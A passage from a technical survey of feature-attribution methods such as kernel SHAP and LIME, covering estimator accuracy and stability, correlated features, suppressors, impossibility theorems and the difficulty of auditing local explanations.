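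With 40 queries per feature, the mean relative squared error over eight datasets was 0.00088 for the library's kernel SHAP, 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP and 0.00014 for the tree-based method. Taking square roots gives relative errors of about 3, 2 and 1 per cent. For datasets with 30 or more features, the black-box model was a random forest, which favours an estimator made of trees. For the smaller datasets, the models were neural networks, and their exact Shapley values were computed by evaluating every mask. The tree-based method's advantage was sometimes larger on these datasets, as on Adult, where the error fell from 0.0016 to 0.000017.

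PolySHAP adds products of features to the regression and then divides each product's coefficient equally among its features. Paired sampling already accounts for interactions between two features, so PolySHAP improves on it only by including interactions among three or more. With 30 features, a regression with all pairs and triples has 4,525 terms, more than twice the number of masks in the default budget, so for larger models the regression can include only some of the triples.

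OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues derive from the odd part, first fits boosted trees. It then finds the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features in the trees and puts only those into the regression. The table shows mean squared errors from their benchmark at roughly 100 queries per feature. The last column is the average rank among 11 estimators over eight tasks.

| Estimator | Cancer (30 features, 2,281 queries) | CG60 (60 features, 5,521 queries) | Crime (101 features, 11,126 queries) | Average rank |
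|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00011 | 0.00014 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000032 | 0.000025 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| PolySHAP, with triples | 0.000040 | not run | not run | 3.25 |
| Regression-adjusted trees | 0.00030 | 0.000076 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0000042 | 0.0000062 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

The errors for Crime are larger because they are in different units. The Cancer results use close to the default budget for 30 features. OddSHAP's squared error there is about an eighth of Leverage SHAP's, and a method based on fractional factorial designs had an even lower error of 0.00000064.

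The regression-adjusted trees had nine times Leverage SHAP's error on these breast cancer data, but only a third of its error in the test by Witter and colleagues, which used 40 queries per feature. The two benchmarks differ in model, error measure and query budget, so the order of the estimators probably depends on the model being explained. Pairing is the safer recommendation because it helped in every comparison here and takes no extra computation per query.

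### LIME and SHAP, run fifty times

Users can't compute the exact values for most models, but they can rerun an explainer and see whether the explanation changes. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* did this 50 times per input, for 100 inputs from each of four datasets. It measured how similar two runs were by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features that both selected divided by the number that at least one selected. If each run selects four features and they share three, the similarity is 3/5. The score for an input is the average similarity over pairs of runs.

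SHAP was slightly more stable than LIME on average, but both had inputs on which the selected features varied widely. Neural networks and support vector machines, which had strongly curved boundaries here, were the hardest to explain consistently. On the ten-feature drug-use data, SHAP gave the same explanation every time because it evaluated all 1,024 masks. On the other three datasets, with 15, 30 and 279 features, it had to sample masks, and its explanations became unstable too. The paper concludes that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

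The similarity score ignores the coefficients, so two explanations with the same four features count as identical even if their coefficients differ in size or sign. The score also depends on how many features the user asks for. Two random choices of eight features out of ten have an average similarity of 0.67, while two random choices of four out of 279 average below 0.01.

Visani and colleagues proposed two indices of LIME's stability. One measures how consistently repeated runs select the same features. The other checks, for each feature, whether the confidence intervals of its coefficient from different runs overlap. Together, they show whether an unstable explanation differs between runs in its features or only in their weights.

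More samples make LIME more stable, and a narrower kernel makes it less so. Suppose the bins are off, the features are standardised and the input lies at the centre of the data. With d features and kernel width ν, the 5,000 weighted samples then carry about as much information as

5,000 × [1 − 1/(1 + ν²)²]^(d/2)

equally weighted ones. With ten features, this comes to about 4,460 at the default width of 2.37, 1,190 at a width of 1, and only 30 at a width of 0.5. Thirty samples are very few for estimating ten slopes and an intercept, so the explanation changes from run to run.

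OptiLIME lets the user control this trade-off by setting the minimum fit that the surrogate must reach. It then searches for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanation at that level. This is more principled than accepting the default, but a stable explanation isn't necessarily a good one, since the all-zero explanations that Gaudel and colleagues got from a very narrow kernel are also perfectly stable.

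### Exact attributions that miss the boundary

The drug-use data allow a check on SHAP without sampling error. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* used LIME and SHAP, with four features each, to explain a random forest on one input. It measured local fidelity by the F1 score, which combines the share of the surrogate's positive labels that are right with the share of the model's positives that the surrogate finds. LIME scored 0.762 and SHAP 0.375. The choice of test points favours LIME, but more model queries could not have raised SHAP's score, because its attributions were already exact.

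The paper also tests the boundary more directly with a measure called prescriptivity. It finds the nearest point at which the surrogate's output is 0.5 and runs the model there. The score is 1 if the model also returns 0.5, and falls to 0 as the model's output approaches 0 or 1. In one example, chosen for its high score, a heart-risk model predicts a risk of 0.81 for a fictional 49-year-old smoker. Following SHAP's explanation means changing three features, including systolic blood pressure, which drops from 235 to 125.5. The model then returns 0.49, almost exactly on the boundary.

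On the random forest for drug use, SHAP did better than LIME by this measure, even though its local fidelity was half as high. SHAP's explanations led to the boundary reliably for linear and logistic models and moderately well for random forests. They worked poorly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, neural networks and support vector machines, no matter how many features they kept. Some of this poor performance may come from turning contributions into slopes, since dividing by the distance from the background inflates the slope of any feature close to its background value, but none of it comes from sampling.

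## Correlated inputs, where the surrogate is fitted to cases that do not occur

More model queries remove kernel SHAP's sampling error, but they don't make its altered inputs realistic. For example, it can keep an applicant's age of 19 and take 30 years of work experience from a background row. LIME preserves even less of the correlation between features, because it draws each one separately. Kernel SHAP takes all the replacement values in an altered input from the same row, so those values are at least consistent with one another.

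With strongly correlated features, these odd combinations make up much of the sample. Two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.95 differ by more than one standard deviation in only 0.16 per cent of real cases, but in 48 per cent of samples if they are drawn independently. For an input at the centre of the data, LIME's default weights reduce that share only to about a third of the total weight, because the weighted samples are still widely spread, as on two moons. The surrogate's coefficients therefore depend partly on the model's outputs for cases that almost never occur.

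### A model that reads one of two features

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a and b, which are standard Gaussian features with correlation r. Its score is f = a, so it does not depend on b. It predicts the positive class where a is zero or more, so the boundary normal is (1, 0) everywhere.

Kernel SHAP's independent replacement fills in a missing feature from any background row, while conditional replacement fills it in from cases that share the values of the kept features. If b is known, the expected value of a is rb, so the two kinds of replacement give the same average score for every mask except the one that keeps only b.

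| Features kept | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a | a | a |
| b | 0 | rb |
| Both | a | a |

With independent replacement, b adds nothing in either order, so the Shapley values are a and 0. With conditional replacement, b adds rb if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley value is rb/2, and a gets the remaining a − rb/2.

For r = 0.8 and the input (0.5, 1.5), independent replacement gives (0.5, 0) and conditional replacement gives (−0.1, 0.6). The conditional values give most of the credit to b, which the model never uses, and a negative score to a, which it does use. Their cosine similarity with the boundary normal is −0.16. But they correctly record how the expected output changes as one learns the features. Learning that b is 1.5 suggests that a is about 1.2, and learning that a is only 0.5 then lowers the expected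 output.

Lundberg and Lee used conditional averages to define what kernel SHAP estimates, but computed the estimates as if the features were independent. Both sides of the later dispute over which approach to use could therefore claim to be defending the method.

### The case for independent replacement

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was right and their definition wrong. It distinguishes a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the model. Those numbers cause the model's output whatever the causal relations among the actual features, so the argument doesn't require knowing those relations. To find the effect of some entries, one sets them to chosen values and lets the others vary as they normally do. Changing the entry for b doesn't change the entry for a, so the average over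 a shouldn't depend on b.

Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, even features the model does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional replacement gave BMI some of the credit, and including BMI in the explanation reduced the relative importance of the other features. Chen and colleagues point out that giving credit to unused features can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out.

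The experiments by Janzing and colleagues add less than their argument does. They computed independent and conditional Shapley values for linear models, using simulated Gaussian data and smartphone movement data, and treated the weight times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct value. That product is the formula for the independent values, so any error in them could only come from estimation, whereas the conditional values would differ from it even if computed perfectly.

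### The case for conditional replacement

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write that kernel SHAP's independence assumption rarely holds in observational data, and that strong dependence between features can make the explanations very wrong even for a linear model. Their extension of kernel SHAP estimates the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones. However, they call an explanation wrong when it is far from the values given by Lundberg and Lee's definition, which Janzing and colleagues reject.

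Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the conditional definition in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, observing that models which agree on all real cases get the same conditional explanation but can get different ones from independent replacement. Suppose b always equals a in the data. The scores a and 11a − 10b are then identical for every real case. At (2, 2), independent replacement gives a and b attributions of (2, 0) for the first score and (22, −20) for the second, while conditional replacement gives (1, 1) for both. The 22 and −20 are needed by someone who wants to know what happens if b changes while a stays fixed, but are of no use to someone who cares only about real cases.

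A model can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, which can make explanations misleading. Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in, garbage-out problem and consider it the clearest reason to avoid independent replacement. They tested for it in outlier detection, using 10,000 synthetic points with 20 features each. In normal points, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent that are outliers, the first five show the opposite value. Isolation forests, which detect outliers by how easily random splits separate them from other points, classified all the data correctly.

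An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement had a much lower error rate. Frye and colleagues trace the errors to splicing, which mixes readings of 0 and 1 and so creates new outliers.

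A calculation for an ideal detector, which returns 1 whenever the readings disagree and 0 otherwise, suggests that splicing is only part of the cause. Independent replacement gives 0.1 to each of the first five features and 0.033 to each of the others, which is the correct ranking. Conditional replacement gives 0.15 and about 0.017, which is the same ranking but with a ratio of nine to one instead of three to one, so only a larger error would upset it. The mistakes in the experiment therefore probably occurred because the forests scored unfamiliar mixtures unevenly, and the ranking from independent replacement was easier to upset.

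The conditional distributions needed for conditional replacement are rarely known, so an analyst must estimate them, for instance with a second trained model. Errors in that model then affect the explanation.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, conclude that the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the application. They call independent replacement "true to the model" and conditional replacement "true to the data". For the score x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with means of zero, independent replacement gives the features credits of (1, 2, 3) regardless of correlation. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, conditional replacement gives (1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2), so the credits for x₂ and x₃ get closer as ρ rises.

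They illustrate each side with an experiment. For the model side, they trained a logistic regression on loan data from LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The ranking from independent replacement lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was bound to happen, because a feature's independent Shapley value in a linear score is exactly how much the score falls when that feature is reset to its average. The experiment is still relevant to a rejected applicant who can change one feature without changing the others.

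For the data side, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent values. But independent values did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours. For scientific discovery, it may therefore be better to change the model than the explanation method.

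Frye and colleagues give more direct evidence of what conditional values measure. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains matched the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the data. So for an accurate model, conditional values show how much each feature helps to predict the label.

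*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which a feature's attribution depends on what causes what in the world. Suppose again that the score is a. If b influences a, then changing b would also change a, and b's attribution is rb/2. If a influences b, or a third factor influences both, changing b does not change a, and b's attribution is 0. This resolves the example, but it requires causal knowledge that users of a black-box explainer often lack.

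### A benchmark with known distributions

On most real datasets, nobody can compute the conditional values exactly. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) generate the features themselves. Their library, XAI-Bench, draws features from distributions such as a Gaussian with known means and correlations, for which a formula gives the distribution of any missing features given the others. They then train a model on labels computed from the features and compare each explainer's attributions with the model's exact conditional Shapley values.

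The table shows the average correlation with those values. The neural network learned a sum of nonlinear functions, and its input features had pairwise correlations of 0.5. The wine and forest-fire data were simulated with the same correlations as two real datasets. The last column gives results for the R package shapr, which implements the method of Aas and colleagues.

| Model and data | LIME | SHAP | shapr |
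|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, synthetic data | 0.711 | 0.810 | 0.930 |
| Decision tree, simulated wine | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.945 |
| Decision tree, simulated forest fires | 0.779 | 0.870 | Not reported |

shapr's lead is what one would expect, because it is the only one of the three that aims at conditional values. SHAP's shortfall combines estimation error with the gap between the two definitions, and the table can't separate them. XAI-Bench also supports independent replacement as the standard, so running both would show how much of the shortfall comes from the definition.

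Liu and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the correlation between the features' attributions and the changes in the classifier's output when conditional replacement fills in one feature at a time. Most explainers became less faithful as the features became more correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, LIME's faithfulness score was up to 90 per cent lower than with independent features.

This drop is hard to interpret because even an explainer that returned the model's true slopes could score badly. At that correlation, the other features predict each one to within roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, so replacing a feature barely changes the input. The change in output then depends as much on the small, essentially random difference between the original and replacement values as on how strongly the model uses the feature.

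### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can help a classifier even if it contains no information about the class by itself. Suppose the class y is 1 or −1. One sensor reads a = y + n, where n is noise, and another reads only the noise, b = n. The score a − b then equals y. Statisticians call b a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from a.

If y = 1 and n = 3, the input is (4, 3), and independent replacement gives Shapley values of 4 for a and −3 for b. The magnitude of b's score grows without limit as the noise grows. Conditional replacement still gives b a nonzero score. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, the conditional values are 0.71 for a and 0.29 for b.

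In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) consider any such credit a mistake, because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the class or linked to it by construction. They summarise two earlier papers led by Wilming that applied this standard to linear problems. One found that popular explainers give suppressors a significant share of the importance, and the other proved for a two-feature example that many methods can give suppressors arbitrarily high importance.

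XAI-TRIS extends the test to nonlinear problems. It consists of images of 64 × 64 pixels that contain T-shaped or L-shaped patterns of four blocks, with 40,000 images per dataset. There are four tasks:

- telling apart two patterns in fixed positions, added to the background;
- the same task with the pattern multiplied into the background;
- telling apart patterns that move and rotate;
- an exclusive-or task, where the class depends on whether the two patterns have the same sign.

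The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlate, so pixels outside a pattern can act as suppressors for those inside it. The ground truth is the set of pixels that belong to the patterns, and one measure is the share of total attribution that falls on them. Two fixed patterns cover at least an eighth of the image, so random attributions would score about that much or slightly more.

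Clark and colleagues tested 16 explainers on up to three kinds of classifier per task, all with test accuracies above 85 per cent. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform random attributions or simple edge detectors, neither of which uses the classifier. Explanations also differed greatly between kinds of classifier trained on the same task. The methods included LIME, but the SHAP examples shown use a gradient-based variant, so the results are weaker evidence about kernel SHAP than about LIME.

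The classifiers' accuracies suggest that some of the supposedly false attributions were true. On the fixed-position task, logistic regression reached 89.7 per cent accuracy with independent noise and 100 per cent with smoothed noise, even though the patterns were fainter in the second case. It probably used surrounding pixels to estimate the noise and subtract it. If so, an explainer that highlights those pixels describes the classifier correctly.

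Penalising weight on a suppressor is therefore fair only for some uses. It is fair if a doctor will take the highlighted part of a scan to be the diseased part, because the weight would mislead them. It is unfair in a test of whether an explainer recovers the decision boundary. In the two-sensor example the boundary normal is (1, −1), so b matters as much as a, and an explainer that left out b would misdescribe the model. Clark and colleagues allow for a classifier that uses only some of the pattern's pixels, by including a measure that doesn't penalise omissions, but they make no similar allowance for one that uses the background. Changing only the background pixels and checking whether the output changes would show which attributions were false.

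### Reading effects in the world from an explanation

Many researchers use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that applied SHAP or LIME. They found that 42 per cent clearly drew such conclusions, for example that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome. Another 15 per cent used ambiguous language.

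To test whether these conclusions would be right, they simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and a linear approval rule. They trained a neural network on the data and explained its predictions for 100 applicants. They checked whether the attributions had the same signs and order as the true effects. SHAP did no better than random numbers on either measure. LIME, with binning turned off, did better than SHAP.

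They repeated the test on 100 datasets with linear rules and between 3 and 100 independent features. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally got the sign right less than half the time, and LIME about half the time. The trained models had test accuracies between 82 and 99 per cent.

SHAP's wrong signs come mostly from how Shapley values are defined. A feature's contribution changes sign at the feature's average, so even exact Shapley values would get about half the signs wrong. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average raised the mean rank correlation on the loan data from about 0 to about 0.6. The definition does not explain LIME's errors, because without bins LIME should find the direction of a linear score. The networks may have learned the wrong weights for some features, which would be an instance of the blame problem.

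Ragodos and colleagues also compared the loan data with a version in which all features were independent. LIME's rank correlation was about 0.2 higher with independent features, and it reliably found the three most important features, which it had rarely or never done with the original data. Part of the improvement comes from a change in the ground truth. In the original data, using more of one's available credit lowers the chance of approval both directly and by lowering the credit score. The true effect includes both, but an explainer that changes credit use while holding the score fixed can find only the direct effect.

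This can't explain all the errors. Being married raises the chance of approval directly and also makes a cosigner more likely, which raises it further. Yet SHAP and LIME almost never gave marriage a positive sign when the two features were linked. The network may again be the source of the error, since correlated features let it predict correctly with the wrong weights. Ragodos and colleagues advise using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data, not to confirm them.

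### What a study should report

Since f = a can give b either 0 or rb/2, a Shapley value means little unless the reader knows how the software replaced missing features. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions:

1. the model and the exact output explained, such as a probability or log-odds;
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling;
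3. the background data or other reference;
4. how the method replaces missing features or draws its samples;
5. the sampling strategy;
6. which mathematical properties the method satisfies;
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the resulting uncertainty;
8. whether the attributions change when someone randomises the model's weights or the training labels;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
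10. known weaknesses that apply to the case.

A reader can tell from the fourth item which of the two answers for b they are looking at. The third item would have removed one of the doubts about SHAP's low scores in the test by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues.

Sarpong and Commey show how short such a report can be, using boosted trees that predict loan defaults from 14 features. The example uses independent replacement with 1,000 reference rows. Under the checklist's last item, they note that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 and that independent replacement "underattributes their joint effect". The word "underattributes" treats the conditional values as correct, although elsewhere Sarpong and Commey recommend independent replacement as the default for tabular data. They call the checklist a proposal, not an agreed standard. It requires authors to state their choice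 of replacement but leaves the justification to them.

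## Piecewise linear models, and what an attribution says about a small change

Even if a study reports every item on Sarpong and Commey's checklist and computes its Shapley values exactly, its readers may be unable to predict how the model's output will change when one feature changes slightly. Two models with a single feature x between 0 and 1 show why. One is f(x) = x, and the other, g, rises with slope 2 until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls with slope 2. Both return 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If the input is 1 and the background is 0, kernel SHAP runs each model only at those two points, so x has a Shapley value of 1 in both. But lowering x from 1 to 0.95 lowers f to 0.95 and raises g to 1.1.

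Suppose one lender uses f and another uses g, and both approve anyone who scores at least 1.1. Both reject an applicant with x = 1. The lender using g would approve the same applicant if x were 0.95, while the lender using f would approve nobody, because f never exceeds 1.

The function g is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. The score of any neural network built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), is also piecewise linear. The table adds what LIME returns at x = 1, assuming that the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that samples are unlimited and that the straight lines continue outside that range.

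| At x = 1 | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| True slope | 1 | −2 |
| Exact Shapley value, background 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, default bins | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, no bins | 1 | −0.63 |

Default LIME also gives both models the same attribution, because in both the average output is 0.5 higher in the top quartile bin than elsewhere. Without bins, LIME gets the sign right here but not always. At x = 0.8, where g is also falling, LIME returns a slope of +0.52 because its weighted samples centre on 0.69 and lie mostly on the rising piece.

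### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that pairs like f and g exist for practically any input and any local behaviour. Their theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus the average output over the background data. (Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy is the same requirement.)
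- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function, value and background.

Exact Shapley values are complete and linear if masked features get independent replacement values. Conditional replacement breaks linearity when features are correlated, since it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

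The theorem treats reading an attribution as a statistical test. A user wants to know, for example, whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases within a distance δ of its current value. The null hypothesis is that it rises, and the alternative is that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability that may depend on the attribution in any way. The test's specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all the models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all the models for which the alternative is true. For any complete and linear method,

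specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee more than guessing does.

Both f and g have an attribution of 1, so the user has to treat them alike. If the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability p when the attribution is 1, the user is right about f with probability 1 − p and about g with probability p. Dividing the attribution by the change in x doesn't help, because it gives a slope of 1 for both.

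To prove the general result, Bilodeau and colleagues had to find such a pair for any two local behaviours. If a model depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity force that feature's attribution to equal the output at the input minus the average output over the background. The local behaviour fixes the output at the input, but changing the model elsewhere can give the average any value. For example, a model could keep g's falling piece from 0.75 to 1 and follow a straight line from 6 at x = 0 to the start of that piece. The attribution at x = 1 would then be −5. If the line started at 1 instead, the attribution would be zero, even though the slope at the input would still be −2.

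This construction needs background data outside the neighbourhood and a class of possible models that includes the bent ones. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second requirement, but linear models don't, which is why dividing a Shapley value by the difference between the feature's value and its background average recovers a linear model's coefficient.

A zero attribution can therefore mislead as badly as a positive one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who analysed eligibility criteria for cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because its proof needs features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion is either in force or not. But the two-feature regression tree described earlier has a relevant yes-or-no feature whose Shapley value is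 exactly zero, so the inference is unsafe for yes-or-no features too.

### How often the sign is wrong

A method that lacks a guarantee for every possible model could still work well on most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs across simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, they put the chance at between 25 and 50 per cent if the background average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1.

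For n = 2, suppose the background values average zero and their squares average 0.6. The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when a is above 2.5, so the signs disagree for about 30 per cent of the curves. With a single background point at 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2 per cent, even though its square, 0.64, meets the stated condition. The range therefore needs a further condition, such as a background average of zero.

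The researchers then tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test inputs per network. For each numerical feature in the tabular data, they made 20 copies of the input with that feature moved by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. They ran the network on the copies to establish the ground truth about whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. For images, they did the same with a sample of ten pixels.

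The tabular experiments used kernel SHAP with 500 masks and 100 background rows, and a version of LIME without bins that fitted a ridge regression to 100 samples drawn close to the input. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but not on others. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing, although the SHAP variant used there masked blocks of pixels and was not kernel SHAP. Moving the features by anything from 1 to 50 per cent of their range gave similar results.

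SHAP's failure on the question of direction is less surprising given that the test, like the loan simulation by Ragodos and colleagues, used the raw Shapley value, whose sign flips at the feature's background average. SHAP also did badly on the question about sensitivity, but the sign can't explain that result because the question used only the attribution's size. The evidence on LIME is purely experimental and comes from a version that sampled much closer to the input than the library does by default.

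### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run LIME or kernel SHAP can also query the model, and a single query at x = 0.95 distinguishes f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this into a test with a guarantee. Suppose a model's output can't change by more than L per unit of a feature, and a user wants to know whether the output stays constant within a distance δ or changes by at least ε. The user queries the model at n random points in that range and concludes that the model is sensitive to the feature if any output differs.

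A model that is truly insensitive always passes. A sensitive one can't hide its departure in an arbitrarily narrow spike, because its slope is limited, so the departure fills a stretch about 2ε/L wide. The chance of detecting it is then

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40 per cent chance of landing in the stretch, and five queries detect the departure 92 per cent of the time. If the departure peaks at the end of the range, only half of the stretch lies inside the range, and it takes eleven queries to raise the chance of detection above 90 per cent. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP under the same limit on slopes, because its proof also works with gently sloping pieces.

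Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the direct test needs about 20,000 queries for over 90 per cent sensitivity when ten features may all change at once. That is fewer than the 102,400 runs that kernel SHAP needs for ten features and 100 background rows, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. If each further feature multiplies the chance of a hit by 0.4, twenty features would take about 200 million queries. Testing ten features one at a time takes about 50 queries, but it misses changes that occur only when two features move together, as in the "or" function when both features are 1.

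### Different neighbourhoods, different lines

The slope at x = 1 and the Shapley value describe g over different ranges. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) build on this idea in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, where they describe eight explanation methods, including LIME and kernel SHAP, as one procedure. The procedure generates altered inputs from some distribution, runs the model on them, and picks the linear surrogate with the smallest average error. The methods differ in the distribution and in how they measure the error.

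In this account, LIME and kernel SHAP both multiply the input by a mask of zeros and ones, and differ only in their weights. This description fits LIME for text better than LIME's default version for tabular data. Han and colleagues add that a surrogate whose inputs are zeros and ones can't strictly approximate a function of continuous features, because the two functions take different inputs. The other group of methods, which includes SmoothGrad and C-LIME, adds small continuous noise to the input. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that samples from a normal distribution around the input.

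Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns models that no linear surrogate can match everywhere. Let d be the largest error that the best possible surrogate makes anywhere in the input space. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. This is because every surrogate has an error of at least d at some point, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains this point.

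The best line for g over the whole range is y = x + 0.375, which is off by at most 0.375. The line y = 3 − 2x matches g exactly from 0.75 to 1 but is off by 3 at x = 0. The line y = x, which kernel SHAP's attribution implies, is exact at 0 and 1 and off by 0.75 at the peak.

This result is weaker than the impossibility theorem because the failure may occur in a neighbourhood the user doesn't care about. For complete and linear methods, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the failure occurs in the neighbourhood of the input itself.

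Han and colleagues propose choosing an explainer that recovers the model whenever the model is as simple as the surrogate. They tested this with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. Gradients and SmoothGrad returned the regression's weights, while LIME and kernel SHAP returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend methods that add continuous noise for continuous features, and LIME or kernel SHAP for binary features. This advice is sound only for readers who want slopes rather than contributions.

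A better argument for their advice is that masks can miss a curve entirely. The function sin(πx) is zero at both 0 and 1, so an explainer that only switches x between those values assigns x an attribution of zero, even though the slope at 1 is −π.

They also trained a neural network on the life-expectancy data and altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important. If the explanation is good, this should change the output little. LIME and kernel SHAP did best when the alteration set features to zero, and gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise. The design of such a test largely determines which method does best, as the choice of ground truth does for linear scores.

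### How much data it takes to check an explanation

A rejected applicant usually can't query the lender's model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether a group of applicants could check a company's explanations by pooling them with their inputs and the decisions they received. The company might have made the explanations up, so the group has to compare them with the decisions.

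Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define an explanation as a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. Its local loss is the share of real cases in the region on which the classifier and the model disagree, so it measures local fidelity on the data instead of on artificial points. The auditor tries to estimate what fraction of explanations have a local loss above some limit γ. Gradient methods and LIME fit this definition fairly well. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that Shapley values don't, because it is unclear which region or classifier a Shapley value refers to.

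An auditor can judge an explanation only with other people's cases that fall inside its region. Let λ be the share of the data in the smallest region. To get both error tolerances down to ε, the auditor needs a number of cases of order at least

1 / (ε · λ^(1 − cε)),

where c is a constant. With fewer, there are models and explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a number of order 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²), ignoring logarithms. Both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely decides whether an audit is feasible.

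In high dimensions, the regions must be tiny for a linear classifier to fit well inside them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data on three concentric spheres of nearly equal radius, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over any ball either gets at least a sixth of the cases in the ball wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With ten features, that is one case in about 20,000. With thirty, it is one in about 69 trillion, so the auditor would never see a second case in the region.

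The difficulty comes from the auditor's lack of access. CLIME, the tool with logical constraints, avoided it by generating its own samples inside the region and running the model on them. An auditor with the same access could do this too, but would need a way to generate realistic cases, since the local loss counts only cases that actually occur. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking explanations of complex models will require a third party with more access than users have. They also warn that a low local loss is necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation can fit the decisions well and still mislead.

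### When a local fit carries over to new cases

Small regions also cause problems for an explainer that isn't designed to mislead but is fit to a limited dataset. LIME avoids this problem because it can draw as many new samples as needed. But MAPLE and RL-LIM, two newer methods, fit every explanation to the same set of real cases, reweighted by how close each case is to the input. Their surrogates may fit those cases well but fit new ones badly.

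*A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) describes a bound on this gap. One term in the bound multiplies how complex a single surrogate can be by a factor ρ, which measures how little the neighbourhoods of different inputs overlap. With m training cases, ρ is 1 if all the neighbourhoods coincide and can reach √m if none overlap. The complexity of a simple surrogate falls as 1/√m, so a hundred times more data cuts the term tenfold if the neighbourhoods coincide, but doesn't reduce it if ρ grows as √m.

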